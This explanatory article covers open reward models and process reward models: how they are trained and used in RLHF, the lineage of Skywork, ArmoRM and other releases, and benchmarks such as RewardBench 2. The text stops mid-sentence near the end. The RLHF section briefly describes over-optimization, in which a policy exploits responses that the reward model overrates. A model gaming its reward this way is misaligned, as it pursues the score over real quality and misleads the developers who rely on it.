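# Openly released reward models and process reward models

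## What a reward model is and what it means to release one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Language model developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers, sort training data and guide further training. Many groups publish the reward models they build, so anyone can download and run them.

Reward models exist because a good answer is easier to recognise than to define. A developer can write a formula for how well a program predicts the next word, but nobody has one for whether a reply is tactful or an explanation is clear. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as the component that lets a system learn from such hard-to-specify signals. The signals are mostly comparisons, in which people, or other language models standing in for them, pick the better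 of two answers. Researchers call the language model that writes the answers the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying things and receiving rewards.

### From preferences to scores

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response refers only vaguely to "the atmosphere and stuff" and physics.

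Collecting such pairs takes a lot of labour. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings for about 33,000 training prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which gives between six and 36 pairs.

To get from pairs to scores, most developers use a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers an item is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is *e* raised to the response's score *r*, the chance that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ on prompt $x$ is the logistic function σ of the score difference:

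$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the Rayleigh answer scores 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the Rayleigh answer a probability of σ(1.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.22), or about 0.82, of being preferred. If the annotator chose it, the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the annotator chose the vague answer, that choice had a probability of only 0.18, and the loss is 1.70. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Each pair pushes on the score gap with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the rejected response, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that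 the model already ranks correctly with high confidence therefore have little effect on training.

The 0.82 is a prediction about annotators, who don't always agree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models matched the preferences of the labelers they had trained on in 72.4% of cases and those of the left-out group in 69.6%. Reducing preferences to one number also raises a theoretical problem. *Lecture 8*, from the same course as Lambert's *Lecture 2*, notes that a single utility function can represent preferences only if they obey certain axioms. Real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and have many dimensions.

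### What a score means

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the probability unchanged, because 102.0 minus 100.5 is still 1.5. Doubling the scores to 4.0 and 1.0 raises the probability to 0.95. The probability therefore depends on the size of the gap between the scores, and the zero point is arbitrary.

The added constant can also differ between prompts. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the model could add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every response to another without changing any probability or loss. More generally, replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + c(x)$ has no effect on them for any function $c$ of the prompt. The training objective therefore doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, and a poem that scores 3.1 isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 2.4.

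Developers sometimes set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero. Raw scores from two different reward models are even harder to compare. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, studied how different models scored the same responses. It first converted the scores into ranks within each prompt, because score ranges can differ widely between models.

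### What people do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring response. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but every answer requires N rounds of generation and scoring. The arbitrary constant $c(x)$ doesn't affect which response is chosen, because all N responses share the same prompt.

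A second use is to filter or label training data. In rejection sampling, the developer generates responses to a batch of prompts (Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more for each), keeps those with the highest scores and fine-tunes the policy on them with ordinary supervised training. The developer can keep the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. Lambert illustrates both methods with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the best response to each prompt keeps those scored 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the best five overall keeps two responses to the third prompt, scored 0.9 and 0.7, and none to the fifth. Lambert warns that the overall ranking can favour easy prompts. The Bradley-Terry algebra also suggests that scores for different prompts may not be comparable, because training doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. To label data,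 the developer uses the reward model to score two new responses, then records the higher-scoring one as chosen and the other as rejected.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model inside the training loop. Developers usually start from a policy that they have already fine-tuned on example answers. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This repeats over thousands of prompts. The quantity to maximise is

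$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where π is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, often the policy as it stood at the start. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. In typical implementations, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty builds up token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each token costs β times the difference between its log probability under the policy and under the reference.

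*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports experiments with β fixed at 0.05. If a response has 200 tokens, each about 10% more probable under the policy than under the reference, the log difference is roughly 0.1 per token and 20 in total. Multiplying by β gives a penalty of about 1.0, so the shift is worthwhile only if the response gains more than about one point of reward.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training. Without the penalty, the policy can find responses that the reward model overrates, and the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimization. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used the penalty for a more basic purpose. Its human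 judges rated style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

Most of this work uses one of two algorithms, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) commonly trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect. It then reinforces the tokens that led to more reward than predicted, and clips each update to keep the policy from changing too much at once. The value model is often about as large as the policy, so it adds a good deal of memory and computation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value model. Instead, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 3, 1, 1 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard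 deviation of 1, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Adding 100 to every reward leaves these advantages unchanged, so the arbitrary constant has no effect here either.

### One solution, scored four ways

For mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning, an outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution, usually by whether its final answer is right. Developers also build process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of the solution.

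For training, a Bradley-Terry model needs two responses to the same prompt. An ORM can learn from single solutions, each labeled right or wrong, and in the classic design the developer copies that label onto every token of the solution. A PRM needs a label at the end of each step, commonly −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct. Lambert points out, however, that some papers use "outcome reward model" for a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, which is still a preference model in which the correct solution is the preferred one.

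Reward models also differ in how they produce a score. A scalar reward model computes one number in a single pass, with no written reasoning. A generative reward model writes a judgement in text, and the developer extracts the score or choice from it. Either type can be a PRM, and Yang and colleagues list generative PRMs that write an analysis of individual steps.

Suppose a solution to the problem "Simplify 16/64" has two steps. Step 1 notes that the numerator and denominator both contain a 6. Step 2 cancels the 6s, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, but cancelling digits is not a valid way to reach it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the kind of output to expect.

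| Scorer | Output for this solution | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar preference model | 0.7 | Meaningful only beside another solution to the same problem, such as one that divides top and bottom by 16 and scores 2.2 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.95 | The estimated chance that the final answer is correct |
| Process reward model | Step 1: 0.98; step 2: 0.04 | The estimated chance that each step is valid |
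| Generative reward model | "The answer is correct, but only common factors cancel, and digits do not. 3 out of 10." | The score comes from the last words of the text |

A good ORM need not score this solution lower, because its training labels cover only final answers. This weakness is serious if the goal is sound reasoning, but minor if only the right number matters.

### When a rule can replace the reward model

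Some tasks need no learned scorer during training. A short program can compare the policy's answer with a known correct answer or, for coding tasks, run unit tests. A reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and reported no significant difference when rewards for formatting were added. Such a program has no learned quirks for the policy to exploit, but incomplete tests can still reward the wrong behaviour.

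According to Yang and colleagues, whether a task needs a learned scorer depends on how its answers can be checked, not on its subject, such as mathematics. Short numerical answers, executable code and constraint puzzles are easy to check. Creative writing and open-ended questions have many good answers and no answer key. Many tasks fall in between. If a user asks for a friendly reply in under 100 words, a program can count the words, but the tone requires judgment. Yang and colleagues describe a system along these lines, which uses code for the hard constraints and a learned model for the soft ones.

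Even with an answer key, a rule can misgrade solutions. Exact matching rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. Malik and colleagues found differences in rounding and units when they graded mathematics for their benchmark, and ended up checking every item in that part by hand. A rule that matches only final answers would also give the 16/64 solution full marks. And a key is available only for problems that someone has already solved. In best-of-N sampling on a user's new question, the correct answer is unknown, so the choice must depend on a learned scorer or another signal, such as agreement among the samples.

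### Open weights, open data, open recipe

"Open" can mean three different things for a reward model, and each permits different checks.

Releasing a reward model with open weights means publishing the model file. Anyone can then run the model on any text, measure its accuracy and check it for biases, such as scoring long answers too highly, without needing anything else from the developer. Malik and colleagues tested QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a downloadable reward model, on their benchmark, and its average score of 76.7 was the second highest among the leading models they list. But testers cannot tell from the file alone why a model scores well. It could have learned to tell good answers from bad ones, or its training set could have contained the test questions.

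Open data means that the training pairs are public as well, so outsiders can search them for test items, read the labels and train other models on them. They can also trace a model's strengths to its data, which they could not do from the weights alone. Skywork-Reward (2024) uses about 80,000 preference pairs curated from existing datasets. Yang and colleagues note that its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2, trains on a large filtered collection. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on the 80,000 Skywork pairs and, separately, on 270,000 pairs from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu project. Among models that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, the best result at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones was 93.7 with the Skywork pairs and 71.3 with the Tulu pairs. On factual accuracy the order reversed, with 62.9 for Skywork and 74.3 for Tulu.

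An open recipe adds the code and settings needed to repeat the training. Lambert's textbook includes small training scripts, which he offers as exercises, not as tuned recipes. Malik and colleagues give a full-scale recipe for the reward models they trained, identifying the two datasets, the public training library and the hyperparameters. They published the recipe before the weights, which they promised to release once the paper was accepted. With a recipe, outsiders can change one part of the training at a time and see the effect. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models this way and tested the custom of making only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Eight of the 18 best models had made two passes. They advise developers who plan to run RLHF to repeat a top-scoring model's recipe within their own training setup instead of downloading the finished checkpoint.

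## How open reward models developed from 2023 to 2026

Some of the earliest openly released reward models came from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant. In January 2023 it published *reward-model-deberta-v3-large*, built on DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model with a few hundred million parameters. DeBERTa is an encoder, so it turns text into numbers that a classifier can use but doesn't write replies. The reward model's page lists three training datasets, which contain human comparisons of answers to questions, human comparisons of summaries, and synthetic pairs. A second version, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, followed on 1 February and added to the training data conversations from Anthropic in which people had picked the better of two replies.

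The new data mainly improved accuracy on conversations. According to OpenAssistant's model card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the first version ranked about 56% of held-out Anthropic pairs correctly, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the second ranked about 69% correctly. On summaries, accuracy fell slightly, from 72.2% to 71.5%. Both versions ranked more than 99.8% of the synthetic pairs correctly, and OpenAssistant suspected that some surface pattern revealed the correct answer. OpenAssistant suggested using the models to evaluate question-answering systems, supply the reward in RLHF and detect toxic replies.

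In November 2023 the LLM-Blender research project released *PairRM*, which also started from DeBERTa. PairRM reads the prompt and both responses together so that it can compare them directly, whereas most reward models score each response separately. Its six training datasets included LLM-Blender's selection of the human comparisons that OpenAssistant had used, and UltraFeedback, a large collection of model-written answers rated by GPT-4. The release included a function for best-of-N sampling, so a user could improve a small chat model's answers with a few lines of code.

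PairRM has about 0.4 billion parameters. Its closest open rival was UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2 and released with UltraFeedback. Despite its size, UltraRM had no clear advantage in LLM-Blender's tests. On one benchmark, PairRM agreed with the reference judgements in 59.1% of cases, compared with 59.9% for UltraRM and 61.9% for GPT-4. On a second benchmark of human preferences, PairRM scored 59%, UltraRM 56% and GPT-4 about 64%, while random choice would score 34%.

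### From encoders to chat models

Developers nevertheless moved to larger models. By 2024 they usually started with a chat model, a language model already trained to follow instructions. They replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score, and then trained the network on preference pairs.

Researchers at Berkeley produced both Starling-RM and Nectar, a preference dataset that other developers later used. They called their method reinforcement learning from AI feedback because a language model supplied the preferences instead of people. The larger Starling reward model has 34 billion parameters. Eurus-RM-7B, about a fifth of that size, was designed for reasoning. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports that the model's developers started from Mistral 7B and trained it on UltraFeedback, UltraInteract and UltraSafety.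 They also changed the training objective to improve performance on reasoning problems.

The InternLM2-Reward models have 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters, so researchers could study the effect of scale. Their developers trained the models on more than 2.4 million preference pairs in English and Chinese, some labelled by people and some by AI. They released the weights but not the preference pairs.

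The RLHFlow group trained FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM on a mixture of eight existing public datasets, including UltraFeedback, UltraInteract and the Anthropic conversations. The mixture has about 700,000 pairs, and others call it Preference 700K. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models wrote roughly 90% of its responses and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of its labels. The mixture gave later developers a large public training set and a baseline.

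Chat models have an advantage over small encoders as a starting point for reward models because they have already been trained on far more text. Telling a working program from a broken one, for example, requires some knowledge of programming, and preference pairs alone teach little of it. Chat models can usually process longer answers as well. PairRM accepts at most 412 tokens of each response, while the average response is 527 tokens long in the data that Skywork, a Chinese AI company, assembled in 2024. PairRM and Skywork's model count tokens differently, but PairRM would probably cut off many of those responses. The second generation of Skywork reward models, from 2025, was trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

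Scores on REWARDBENCH 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, suggest how large the difference became. Random choice would score about 25 on most of it. OpenAssistant's second DeBERTa model has an official average of 32.0, as quoted in *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, the model card for a hobby-scale project. A 0.6-billion-parameter reward model that Skywork built on the language model Qwen3 is only slightly larger but averages 61.3. Skywork also had vastly more training data, so the base model doesn't explain the whole gap.

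The hobby project weakly suggests that data alone would not have closed the gap. Its 184-million-parameter DeBERTa learned UltraFeedback-style preferences and beat OpenAssistant's model by 10 points on data of that kind, but it averaged 25.3 on REWARDBENCH 2, no better than guessing. One very small model is little evidence of what a larger encoder could do.

Comparisons within a family of models isolate the effect of size more cleanly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested many open reward models on seven benchmarks. On the original RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score, the InternLM2 models scored 82.0, 87.6 and 90.2 in order of size. On RewardBench 2 they scored 39.0, 53.4 and 56.3. On both benchmarks, most of the gain came between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The base model matters even at equal size.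 Skywork's 2025 models with 8 billion parameters share training data, but the one built on Llama 3.1 averages 85.8 over the seven benchmarks and the one built on Qwen3 averages 79.3.

### One model's scores become the next model's data

ArmoRM, also from RLHFlow, extended FsfairX. It predicts 19 qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them into one score. It led RewardBench when it came out, and its use as a source of labels was just as influential.

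Magpie used chat models to write both the user's questions and the answers for a set of synthetic datasets. It collected five answers to each question, scored them with ArmoRM and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. It formatted these pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. ArmoRM's scores could therefore influence a policy even though ArmoRM was not used during the policy's training.

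Skywork then trained reward models on the same pairs. Of the 81,973 pairs it selected for its 2024 dataset, 59,539 come from Magpie, so the models learned largely from ArmoRM, which labelled the better response in about 73% of the data. GPT-4 labelled another 10%, and people labelled the remaining 17%.

Errors can spread the same way. Liu and colleagues noticed in 2024 that ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model higher than answers from 70-billion-parameter models. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and, before choosing which pairs to keep, subtracted 0.1 from every score in the small model's dataset and 0.05 from every score in one of the larger models' datasets. Subtracting a constant from every score in a dataset changes which pairs are selected but not which answer in a pair ranks higher, so any mistakes in ArmoRM's rankings stayed in the labels.

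The Skywork team also used an early version of its own reward model to filter the safety data, which contained both ordinary prompts and adversarial ones written to elicit harmful replies. The early model already ranked the ordinary pairs well, so the team dropped them. Training on all the adversarial pairs improved safety, but the loss in general judgement outweighed the gain. The team therefore kept only the adversarial pairs that the early model had classified correctly, which raised safety scores with little loss elsewhere. However, this filter removed the pairs that the early model got wrong, some of which may have been the most informative.

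NVIDIA relied more on human labels. Its HelpSteer2 dataset has only about 10,000 pairs, but human annotators rated every response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA used HelpSteer2 to help train Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a 340-billion-parameter model that was the strongest on RewardBench before Skywork's release. It later released a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1, which is much easier to run. Other developers also trained models on HelpSteer2 data, including Skywork, which used 7,221 of its pairs.

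With these ingredients Skywork released two reward models in 2024, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models. Liu and colleagues trained both base models on three datasets of different sizes and reported their RewardBench averages:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's collection before filtering, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
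| Skywork's selection, about 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching collections, and the filtering added only about a point. Developers could now train a leading reward model with about a ninth as much data as Preference 700K.

Other groups adopted the dataset quickly. Skywork removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench and reissued the rest as version 0.2. INF Tech, another developer, used GPT-4o to rate how much better each chosen response was than the rejected one. It added these ratings as weights and published the result as a new dataset, which it used to train INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. Judgements that ArmoRM had made for Magpie could therefore pass through two further datasets into the training data of a 70-billion-parameter reward model from a different company.

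### Sixteen of the top twenty

In 2025 Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on highly similar data. The common source was Skywork's 2024 release. They concluded that progress in open preference data and reward models had stagnated since September 2024.

The Skywork team had a stake in this argument because it was introducing a new dataset as the remedy, and "highly similar" leaves room for judgement. But the team's benchmark results are consistent with the argument. The table gives scores from that paper. The average covers all seven benchmarks, including RewardBench.

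| Reward model | Starting point | Training data | RewardBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | Mistral 7B | UltraInteract, UltraFeedback, UltraSafety | 83.3 | 64.9 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | InternLM2 | 2.4 million private pairs | 90.2 | 67.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Llama 3 8B | Preference 700K | 84.7 | 67.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | FsfairX | Preference 700K | 90.4 | 67.4 |
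| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 27B | Skywork pairs, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 71.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork's Gemma model | Not given in the paper | 94.4 | 65.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Skywork pairs with GPT-4o weights | 95.1 | 73.8 |

ArmoRM beat FsfairX by 5.7 points on RewardBench, but the two have almost the same average over the seven benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B matches the Skywork model on RewardBench and does well on REWARDBENCH 2, but it gets only 52.3% of pairs right on a benchmark of real users' preferences, where guessing would get 50%. Several groups had modified the Gemma-based Skywork model or its training loss, but none of the variants that Liu and colleagues tested beat the original's average. INF-ORM improved on that average by 2.6 points, though it is more than twice as large.

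After Skywork's 2024 release, Liu and colleagues filtered the data further and added 20,000 pairs they had earlier discarded. The 27-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose to 96.8. They held that version back, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gain came from better judgement or from overfitting to the benchmark.

The 16-of-20 count suggests that agreement between reward models can be weaker evidence than it appears. If four models that learned from the same ArmoRM labels prefer the same answer, their agreement is closer to one judgment than to four independent ones. A developer who trains a policy with one Skywork derivative and checks the result with another may miss the mistakes that both inherited. A leaderboard full of related models also makes the field look more active than it is, since twenty entries may contain only a handful of independent attempts to collect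 preferences.

Reward models trained on different data are still not fully independent if they share a base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading RewardBench models, all built on Llama or Gemma. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In earlier work with the same method, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how differently the models ranked tokens. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data, and the Gemma model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

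That result means that reward models trained on the same data can still differ somewhat if they start from different base models. It also means that two groups can collect separate data and still end up with similar reward models if both start from Llama. Three of the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined in detail are built on Llama 3 or 3.1, and two of those also share Skywork data. They therefore caution that patterns common to the five may come from shared base models or data.

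### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the models in use in 2026

Skywork responded in 2025 by collecting far more data. It gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from over 40 public sources and selected 26 million of them. People checked a small part, and language models checked much more. Reward models also did much of the sorting. The team trained one reward model only on human-verified pairs. In the large-scale stage, one filter kept a pair if its label agreed with that model and with either a panel of language models or the best reward model from the earlier stage. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new labelling.

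The result was Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The Llama 3.1 8B version averages 85.8 over the seven benchmarks, 12 points above INF-ORM, a model almost nine times its size. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model beats INF-ORM on average, 75.2 to 73.8. These figures come from Skywork's own tests, but they suggest that open reward models had not reached a limit in 2024, since the team used the same standard Bradley-Terry loss as before and base models of modest size.

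V2 still built on earlier datasets. Liu and colleagues began their human checks with version 0.2 of the 2024 Skywork pairs, most of them labeled by ArmoRM, and added Preference 700K in the next stage. More than 99% of the full collection contains prompts or responses written by language models. The human reviewers could correct inherited labels, but they were mostly checking text that earlier models had written.

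The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) accompanied REWARDBENCH 2 with seven reward models trained from various Llama 3.1 checkpoints, and Malik and colleagues promised to release the weights. Alibaba's Qwen team released WorldPM-72B, which is not a Llama derivative. By July 2026, Ghazaryan and Dönmez had run WorldPM and two of the Ai2 models among 27 publicly available models, so the weights of at least those two Ai2 models were available to outside researchers.

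The older releases remained in heavy use. Among the dedicated reward models in that pool, which did not include Skywork-Reward-V2, the two most downloaded were both from 2024. In the 30 days up to 27 July 2026, users downloaded the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model 77,305 times and ArmoRM 42,101 times. INF-ORM, which had the highest RewardBench score in the pool, had 84 downloads in the same period. It has 70 billion parameters and needs far more hardware than either of the popular models. Older data also remained in use. In their 2026 experiments, Christian and colleagues used Skywork's version 0.2 pairs as one of two datasets for training new reward models.

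## How reward models are tested and ranked

An accuracy benchmark for reward models is a set of prompts, each with one response labelled as better and one or more labelled as worse. The reward model scores every response, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the better response scores highest. Usually only the order of the scores within a prompt matters, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10.

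The meaning of a benchmark score depends on where the labels come from. Some benchmarks use responses whose correctness can be verified, such as a working program and one with a bug. Others use the preferences of people or language models as labels, so a high score means the reward model agrees with those judges.

### RewardBench

Ai2 released RewardBench in 2024, and it became the standard test. Its 2,985 items each have one chosen and one rejected response, so random scores would get about 50% right. The leaderboard page on Hugging Face sorts the items into four groups:

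- Chat (358 items) mostly compares a strong model's answer with a weak one's.
- Chat Hard (456) includes fluent answers to a slightly different question from the one in the prompt.
- Safety (740) covers both harmful replies and needless refusals of harmless requests.
- Reasoning (1,431) compares correct solutions and programs with faulty ones.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) swap the Safety and Reasoning counts. Ai2's list has 447 mathematics and 984 programming items, for a Reasoning total of 1,431. The scoring formula gives the mathematics items extra weight so that the two subjects count equally.

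Some items can be judged correctly by length alone. In the easiest chat subset, the chosen texts average 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646, including the prompt, so always picking the longer response would work well. It would work badly on one of the adversarial subsets in Chat Hard, where the rejected texts are more than twice as long as the chosen ones.

Three of the top five models in Ai2's announcement of the *RewardBench* leaderboard were chat models trained with DPO, which can also serve as reward models. Dedicated reward models soon overtook them. ArmoRM, an early leader, had fallen to 24th by September 2025, according to Christian and colleagues. The best open models scored about 95 out of 100, which left little room to distinguish between them.

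*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as nearly saturated and argues that its design favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard and added a warning that many of the top models had been trained on contaminated data.

### Style, correctness and everyday use

RM-Bench separates substance from presentation. It compares correct responses with responses that contain a subtle error, and it varies the length and formatting of both. In the easy comparisons the correct response has the more polished style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong response looks better. The prompts cover chat, mathematics, code and safety. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects scores for many open models, including these:

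| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 72.1 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The older Skywork model averages 67.6, but it does worse than chance on the hard comparisons, preferring the better-looking wrong response about 58% of the time. InternLM2-20B scores four points lower than the Skywork model on RewardBench but 20 points higher on the hard comparisons.

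RMB is broader and much larger. *Reason Only When Needed* reports that it has 25,845 test instances from 49 real-world scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Some instances are pairs, and others have several candidates from which the reward model must pick the best, as in best-of-N sampling.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two halves, which researchers usually report separately. The preference half measures a reward model's agreement with real users' choices. The correctness half uses questions with known answers, each with many candidate responses.

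JudgeBench also tests correctness, with response pairs drawn from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 270. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that GPT-4o and top reward models scored only about 64%, but several open reward models have since passed 70%.

### RewardBench 2

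Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original and harder to prepare for. About 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Earlier benchmarks often borrowed prompts from the tests that developers use to grade policies, which can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. The team ensured that none of its prompts overlapped with 20 such tests.

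The benchmark has 1,865 items in six domains. The June 2025 paper also gives a total of 1,876 in one passage, but its domain counts add up to 1,865, which *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also uses.

| Domain | Items | What is wrong with the rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
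| Math | 183 | They reach the wrong answer |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where a full or partial refusal is right |
| Focus | 495 | They drift from the question |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong answers to a question with several right ones |

For factuality, the team collected both natural mistakes and subtle errors that it told models to insert. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, but any mistake both models made would remain in the labels. Natural mistakes were harder for reward models to spot than inserted ones.

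The instruction-following items needed a different safeguard, because a dull response that follows the prompt's rule isn't obviously better than an excellent one that breaks it. All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so their general quality is similar, and a program checks whether each one follows the rule.

Outside the Ties domain, each item has one right response and three wrong ones, so chance accuracy falls to 25%. The format alone also lowers the scores of good models. Suppose a model scores the right response above a given wrong one 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the right response first 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. The actual drop should be smaller, because all three comparisons use the same score for the right response and so aren't independent.

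The Ties domain measures something that ordinary accuracy misses. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should put every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The Ties score is a weighted combination of those two requirements. Here are invented scores from two models:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
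| Green (right) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Violet (right) | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pink (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both models rank all the right answers above the wrong ones. In model A, the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one is 1.2, which exceeds the spread of 0.8 among the right answers, so it meets both requirements. Model B has a gap of 0.5 and a spread of 3.5, so it fails the margin requirement. In RLHF, a policy trained with model B would gain seven times as much reward for changing "violet" to "red" as for changing "brown" to "violet".

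Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original benchmark. INF-ORM fell from 95.1 to 76.5, and ArmoRM from 90.4 to 66.5. Among the scalar reward models in the June 2025 table, most scored above 85 on safety, but scores ranged from 57.9 to 70.5 on mathematics and from 35.0 to 45.0 on precise instruction following.

Small score differences in the weaker domains mean little. Instruction following has 160 items, and at an accuracy near 40% the standard error is almost four points, so INF-ORM's 41.9 is not clearly better than QRM-Gemma's 37.2. But all six domains count equally in the final average, so an instruction-following item has about three times the weight of a Focus item.

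### How far the benchmarks agree

Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 leading open reward models and found only weak correlations among the benchmarks. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to do better elsewhere too, but the pattern broke down near the top. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, results on the other tests could improve, worsen or stay about the same. These scores from their tests show how much the choice of benchmark can matter:

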